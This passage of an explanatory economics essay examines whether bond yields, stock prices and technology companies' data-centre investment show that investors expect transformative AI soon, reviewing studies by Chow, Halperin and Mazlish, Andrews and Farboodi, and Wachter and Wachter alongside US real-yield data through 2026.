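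The weaker result for the longer window is unsurprising because the windows overlap. In 2025 there were 16 release dates and about 250 trading days, so with 61-day windows, a typical day falls within about four of them. The regression fully accounts for this overlap only if every release affects yields in the same way.

Another test keeps the pattern of release dates intact and shifts the bond data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This accounts for companies timing their releases in response to each other. The corrected p-values were 0.080 for the shorter window and 0.150 for the longer one, although the test required dropping every release after July 7, 2025.

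The result is stronger for releases around which the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier. Andrews and Farboodi found 17 such dates, and 13 around which the forecast moved later. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows in the random-date test. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast shifted further toward an earlier date.

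No single event explains the estimated decline around the 17 dates. One pair of releases came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, but the results are similar without that pair. The decline also appears separately before 2024, in 2024 and in 2025. At long maturities, it remains significant after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news, and when the random comparison dates are drawn from Federal Reserve meetings or Treasury auctions instead of the whole calendar.

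So the decline was probably real, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish would predict a rise. In a simple model with one representative investor, the decline could mean that investors lowered their expectations of growth, became less worried about extinction, or became more uncertain and saved more as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi find that uncertainty played little part. If lower growth expectations explained the whole decline, the average release would have reduced expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, assuming σ = 2. If a lower chance of extreme outcomes explained all of it, the average release would have reduced their yearly probability by 0.098 percentage points. These outcomes include extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters, since a bond would be worthless in either.

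Both explanations are hard to believe when their effects are added up over 30 releases. One implies that expected growth fell by about 1.5 points, most of the economy's ordinary growth rate, during a boom in AI. The other implies that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.9 points, and so was at least 2.9% before ChatGPT came out. That risk would have added about 2.9 points to real rates, but the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so without the risk it would have been about −1.3%. The totals would be more plausible if investors reversed their views between releases, but then the 30 declines would be weak evidence of what investors believe now.

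Extreme outcomes also cannot be the whole explanation. If investors had only become less worried about a future in which all bonds are worthless, the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds with the same maturity would have risen by the same percentage. But at maturities of nine years or more, ordinary bonds rose more.

More complicated models allow yields to fall even as expected growth rises. AI could hurt people who rely on safe bonds while enriching shareholders, as in Maresca's 2026 model. The gains could also go to wealthy households that save most of their money, which would increase the supply of savings. Or faster growth could improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against that last explanation, since the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral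 Rates?* attributes about half of the decline to the term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long bonds.

In an abstract of the September 2025 version, included in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi interpret the decline only through the simple model, as lower expected growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. By July 2026, they had concluded that their data cannot show which explanation is right, only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

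They also struggle to explain why yields did not rise around the 13 dates when the forecast moved later. Their best guess is that those releases were not really bad news. The probability on another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence by 2040, rose around three of those dates and fell around only one.

The direction of this change in yields is a bigger problem for Halperin's argument than its size. If news of faster AI progress lowers yields, a low yield is a less reliable sign that investors expect slow progress. The fall of 0.1 percentage points is tiny next to the 3 to 13 points that short timelines should add to long-term rates, so it could be the net result of several effects that mostly cancel out. Other forces moved yields far more between the end of 2022 and May 2026, when the 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% to about 2.7%.

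### Why share prices are harder to interpret

Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic change around the releases in the S&P 500, or even in the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several of these companies use. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had already argued, in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, that share prices are close to useless for this purpose.

Extinction would make every share worthless, so a high share price can reflect hopes for aligned AI but is little evidence about the risk of unaligned AI. Shareholders might not profit much even if AI goes well. OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' profits, and a government might seize any company that built such powerful AI. The successful company might also be privately owned, so even if investors thought OpenAI would build transformative AI within a year, stock indexes would not necessarily reflect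 that belief.

Interest rates complicate things further. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the interest rate, and fast growth raises both. If dividends grow at the same rate g as the economy, and we ignore risk, the price is the next dividend divided by r − g. Substituting the Ramsey rule gives:

price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + (σ − 1)g)

If σ is above 1, faster growth lowers share prices relative to dividends. With ρ at 1% and σ at 2, for example, raising growth from 2% to 5% cuts the price from about 33 times the dividend to about 17 times. If σ is below 1, faster growth raises share prices relative to dividends, and if σ is exactly 1, it has no effect on that ratio.

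The co-authors state this condition backwards, both here and in the 2023 paper. They write that growth lowers share prices when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (1/σ) is greater than 1, but it does so when the elasticity is less than 1. The paper's example, an elasticity of 0.1 from a study of mortgages, fits the corrected version. Their broader point still holds, because economists disagree about whether the elasticity is above or below 1. The mortgage study implies that σ is 10, so news of faster growth should lower share prices sharply, while the co-authors' own regressions put σ near 0.5, so the same news should raise them.

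A reader suggested comparing AI companies with other companies, since a higher interest rate would affect both. The comparison would help with the discounting problem, but not with extinction, nationalisation or private ownership. Another reader pointed out that nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth if investors expected no AI boom. Land and commodities might become very valuable if AI can replace workers but not raw materials, but extinction and higher interest rates would lower their value too.

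### What technology companies' spending implies

A company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres presumably expects to earn the money back. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use this assumption to infer what technology companies believe. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Their forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, although none of the companies had given official guidance for that year.

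In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so a surge in investment shows how much more productive the company thinks AI has become. They assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year. If companies' investment in 2022 only replaced what wore out, they owned about $620 billion of AI capital that year. Investment from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which has to pay for both expansion and replacement. That total is consistent with productivity in the AI sector having risen by a factor of about 2.7.

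What happens next depends on whether there are more jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump in 2029 and the same chance in 2030. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty and did not infer it from investment.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Average extra growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8% |
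| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 8.3% |

The estimate for the years after 2030 uses stock prices. In May 2026, the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends. If investors want a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. In the model, that growth requires a 4% chance of another jump each year. This part of the estimate has the problems that Chow and colleagues see in share prices. A low dividend yield can also mean that companies are buying back their shares instead of paying dividends.

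Even with 7% expected long-run growth, the risk-free rate in the model rises by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about 3 points. The risk-free rate rises so little partly because the growth comes in rare jumps. With σ = 1, a 4% yearly chance of a boom can add at most about 4 points to the interest rate, even if the boom makes people so rich that bonds are worthless to them. In the model, a boom makes a bond's payoff worth about half as much, so the increase is about 2 points. If people are more averse to risk, precautionary saving removes most of that increase.

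Government bond yields might rise even less, because faster growth would make government debt safer. Wachter and Wachter calculate that an extra 2 percentage points of annual growth for 30 years would reduce US government debt from about 120% of GDP to about 65%. The added safety could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the increase in yields.

The companies could be wrong, as investors were in the late 1990s when they paid for far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. The five companies could also be overinvesting because each hopes to win the whole market. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and the implied rise in productivity ranged from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This makes it less likely that rivalry explains all of the spending, but all five companies could still be too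 optimistic.

Heavy investment in AI is also compatible with low interest rates for a simpler reason. Technology companies could be right to spend this much, and bond investors right to accept low yields, without either group expecting aligned transformative AI as Chow and colleagues define it. Even the singularity scenario adds an average of 8.3% a year to growth, far below the 30% in their definition.

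## What low rates imply: long timelines or mispriced bonds

The 2023 post's conclusion depends on long-term real rates being low, as they were when it came out. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022, was below zero as late as March, and ended the year at 1.6%. Some rates abroad were far lower. Chow and colleagues point out that in autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. A buyer who holds it to maturity will get back about 30% of the buying power she lent. British pension funds buy such bonds to match their promises to retirees, so this yield is weaker evidence about growth than it looks. Austria's 100-year bond yielded less than 3% even before subtracting inflation.

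Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit. They were most confident about the next ten years, because a high chance of transformative AI that soon should have pushed long-term rates far above anything in their data.

A third possibility is that investors expect AI soon and are right to accept low yields anyway. Maresca's 2026 model allows for this, and the fall in yields that Andrews and Farboodi found around AI releases is consistent with it. Low rates imply either long timelines or mispriced bonds only if AI raises interest rates.

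### Why trust the bond market?

The efficient market hypothesis allows prices to be wrong. Chow and colleagues write that the current price of any asset is almost certainly wrong, but that nobody knows in which direction.

They give two examples of markets working out something the public had not been told. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before any definitive information came out. In 1954, after the US announced its hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian, who worked at the military research organisation RAND, concluded that the bombs contained lithium and circulated a paper about it. RAND's leaders, who apparently knew he was right, suppressed it.

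In both cases, some people already knew the answer or had a good idea of it, and trading could spread what they knew. Nobody has comparable knowledge of when transformative AI will arrive. Both answers also came out fairly soon, so a trader who guessed correctly could expect to profit. Chow and colleagues leave tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons to future work, so the case for trusting 30-year bond prices is incomplete.

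The EMH is hard to test because showing that a price is wrong requires a model of the right price, and if the two differ, the model may be at fault. Eugene Fama described this "joint hypothesis problem" in 1970. The co-authors' model, for example, overpredicts real rates even with no chance of transformative AI. They reasonably attributed that gap to the model's flaws, but someone who expects transformative AI soon can say the same of the three percentage points that the Cotra forecast adds.

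A commenter on the 2023 post made the more basic objection that bond yields contain no information about transformative AI if hardly any bond traders have thought about it. The commenter argued that prices predict a company's success well because many traders study companies, and the traders who do it well get more money to trade with. Other commenters answered that AI was already getting plenty of attention, and that people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong. Another reader replied that Jane Street doesn't make years-long bets on interest rates, so a trader who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

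This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. In February 2026, US shares fell after the research firm Citrini published an essay describing a scenario in which AI replaces white-collar workers and consumer spending collapses by 2028. Halperin told the Mercatus Center interviewer that the episode showed how far ahead investors look, but that he wasn't convinced the essay's economics were sound. If the essay did cause the fall, investors were paying attention to AI but may not have been reasoning well about it.

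The commenters also argued about whether markets reacted too late to COVID. US shares began to crash on February 20, 2020, two weeks after one commenter and her housemates had discussed what to stock up on. Another commenter defended the timing, because February 21 was the first day that at least three countries besides China reported ten or more new cases. Even if the first commenter is right, investors were only a few weeks late, which would hardly matter for AI that is 20 years away. But investors had seen epidemics before, and they could react once cases appeared.

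### Shorting bonds and borrowing money

Someone who thinks investors are underestimating AI can bet that interest rates will rise. The simplest way is to short government bonds, which means borrowing bonds and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written about doing this with 30-year bonds.

Chow and colleagues estimated how much money was at stake. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasuries with an average duration of 4. If yields rose by 3 points, those bonds would lose 12% of their value, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to maturity accounted for 55% of this sensitivity, so the same rise in long-term yields alone would cost bondholders about $1.1 trillion. Chow and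 colleagues rounded this down to $1 trillion and doubted that professional investors would pass up that much money.

A bet against the longest bonds would pay much more per dollar. By the same arithmetic, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 would lose 60% if yields rose 3 points. The true loss would be closer to 45%, because each further rise in yields takes less off the price.

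The bet would have worked so far, though not necessarily because of AI. The 30-year real yield rose by about 1.4 points between the end of 2022 and August 2026, which would reduce the value of a fund with a duration of 20 by about a quarter, ignoring interest and financing costs. For example, the Treasury sold a 30-year inflation-linked bond in February 2026 at a yield of 2.473%. It sold more of the same bond in August at 2.973%, as Enna (2026) reports in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*. That half-point rise lowered the bond's price by roughly 10% in six months.

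Someone who is right about AI can still lose money this way. Yields might fall first and force her to close the position at a loss, or unaligned AI might kill everyone overnight, before investors noticed anything. Chow and colleagues reply that the second possibility is a reason to refuse the bet only if she both expects a very sudden takeover and doubts that investors would see it coming.

The alternative is to borrow now and spend the money. This doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds, since the borrower gains from having the money early. In the 2023 model, someone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years should be willing to borrow for 30 years at up to about 9% above inflation. If she expects 2% inflation, a 7% loan would cost her only about 5% after inflation. With the Cotra forecast, her limit would be 5.9%, and the same loan would be barely worth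 taking. These limits apply to a small loan, since a large one could ruin her if AI came late and she had to repay it from an ordinary income.

Chow and colleagues mainly had philanthropists in mind, who could borrow to fund AI safety work while it might still affect the outcome. They call this "impatient philanthropy", a play on Phil Trammell's argument that donors who care equally about all generations should invest their money and give it away much later. They ask donors only to plan with a discount rate that matches their own beliefs about AI. The opportunity has since shrunk. Long-term real rates were near zero in early 2022, before any markup for the borrower's credit risk, and had risen to about 3% by August 2026.

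### Would people who expect AI soon move interest rates?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted, for the sake of argument, that transformative AI would make money nearly worthless, and argued that this undermines the conclusion. A machine that paid $100 the day after transformative AI arrived would be useless to its owner, who would by then be dead or too rich to care about the money. Nobody would pay for the machine the day before, so nobody would pay for it the day before that, and so on back to the present. A bet that pays off only when transformative AI arrives is therefore worthless, even to someone who is sure to win it.

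Investors who expect AI soon could also push rates up by saving less and consuming more, but there is a limit to how much even a billionaire can consume. The critic put the world's total assets at $500 trillion or more and annual saving at a quarter to a third of world GDP, and estimated that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved. On this view, interest rates reflect the expectations of upper-middle-class savers more than those of the best-informed investors.

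Unlike owning the machine, shorting a bond pays off whenever yields rise, which could be years before AI arrives. If yields rose by 3 points in 2031 and AI arrived in 2036, an investor would have five years to enjoy her profits, but if everyone caught on only a month before AI arrived, the profits would be useless to her. So she is betting on how early other people will change their minds. One commenter on the 2023 post worried about a long plateau, in which everyone open to the idea has already placed the bet and the rest of the world remains sceptical. An investor who expects such a plateau might never short bonds.

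Borrowing avoids the problem for the borrower, since it can be a good idea for someone who expects AI soon even if nobody else ever agrees with her. But for the same reason, a few such people can borrow as much as they like without moving the interest rate, and a forecast based on the rate then won't reflect what they know.

The critic's argument overlooks investment. A few people who expect a lot from AI can affect interest rates if they run large companies. One person can consume only so much, but a company that expects AI to be very valuable can spend almost any amount on data centres. The five technology companies that Wachter and Wachter studied forecast about $755 billion of capital investment for 2026, roughly 2–3% of the world's annual saving. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin mentioned a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest ever by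 a company with a good credit rating. He said such borrowing was probably already pushing rates up.

Interest rates are still a weaker forecast than the lithium example suggests. The few people who knew about the lithium could buy shares and spend the profits the next year, but people who expect transformative AI may never get to spend theirs. Interest rates can show what the people who control most of the world's capital expect, but if those people are wrong, a well-informed minority has less reason than usual to bet against them.

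A prediction market on advanced AI would have some of the same problems. Halperin, by then at the University of Virginia, complained on the podcast Justified Posteriors that no such market covers long horizons. The best he knew of was a contract on the exchange Kalshi about whether a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. That contract may work well because passing the test wouldn't make money worthless, whereas a contract on transformative AI would pay the winners when they had least use for the money.

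### Real yields since 2022

Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote. The 30-year real yield averaged 0.8% in 2022, 1.8% in 2023, 2.2% in 2024 and 2.5% in 2025, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. The rise was uneven, with the monthly yield reaching 2.48% in October 2023, falling to 1.93% by September 2024, and standing at 2.73% in May 2026.

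It rose further over the summer. The August auction that Enna describes produced the highest yield on a new 30-year inflation-linked bond since October 2001, when one sold at 3.465%. On August 4, 2026, the 30-year real yield was 2.96% and the 10-year was 2.40%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). By December 3, the 10-year real yield had reached 2.95%, Lange reports in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

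Under the shortcut formula, if AI expectations alone raised the 30-year rate by one point, that would imply about a 26% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. The 1.4-point increase between the end of 2022 and August 2026 would imply about 34%, compared with 63% in the Cotra forecast. The 10-year yield rose by 1.35 points between the end of 2022 and early December 2026, which would imply only about a 13% chance within ten years.

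These figures probably overstate AI's role, since they attribute the whole increase to it. They aren't a strict upper limit, because something else could have pushed yields down over the same period. Given these figures, someone who accepts the model can still say, as in 2023, that investors give transformative AI a low chance in the next ten years, but it is harder to say this about the next 30.

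### What pushed yields up

Chow and colleagues attributed the rise during 2022 to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Later increases also followed events that had little to do with AI. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to big jumps after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the start of the US war with Iran. About a third of the increase in the 30-year real yield between the end of 2022 and August 2026 came after February 2026. Enna blames the war's effect on inflation, along with growing government and corporate borrowing.

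*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields between late February and late September 2026 was in real yields rather than compensation for inflation. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models of the 10-year yield, as EconoTimes reports in *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). In all three, higher expected short-term rates accounted for much of the year's increase, but the models gave different results for the term premium.

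That could mean investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates high until inflation falls. Consumer prices rose by 4.1% in the year to October. It could also mean they expect a stronger economy in which rates stay high permanently.

Comparing maturities helps separate these explanations. A 30-year yield is roughly the average yearly rate expected over 30 years, plus a risk premium. Removing the first ten years leaves an average for the last 20. At the end of 2022, when the 10-year and 30-year real yields were both 1.6%, this later average was also 1.6%. On August 4, 2026, it was about 3.2%. The Federal Reserve's effort to lower today's inflation should be long over by 2036, so it can't easily explain this increase of about 1.6 points.

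Government deficits could explain higher yields, because a government that keeps borrowing heavily has to offer lenders higher interest rates. So could lasting demand for capital from AI companies, a larger risk premium, or faster expected growth. Yields alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

November 2026 provides some evidence against AI optimism as the main cause of the latest rise. AI shares sold off and investors worried that spending on data centres would slow, yet inflation-linked bonds lost 1.9% worldwide, compared with 0.4% for ordinary government bonds, according to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. It was the widest monthly gap since December 2022. The inflation rate implied by US 10-year yields fell from 2.36% to 2.15%. If hopes for AI had been holding real yields up, those yields should have fallen along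 with the shares. But investors may have wanted less protection against inflation as oil prices fell, which would raise the yields on inflation-linked bonds without any change in expected growth.

Halperin discussed the rise on March 31, 2026, when the 30-year real yield was 2.75%. He called the yield the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explained most of the increase since the pandemic. He said investors were not predicting an AI-driven explosion in growth in the next five or ten years, or "maybe even the next 20". He considers such an explosion quite possible in the longer run, if AI comes close to automating all human labour.

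He was much less sure that anyone could detect a smaller boom. He said growth of 5% a year would be astounding for the US but hard to detect from interest rates. Under the Ramsey rule, with σ at 0.5, close to the co-authors' estimate, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% would add 1.5 percentage points to the real rate. The 30-year yield has risen by about that much since 2022, but deficits, war and monetary policy could also have caused that increase.
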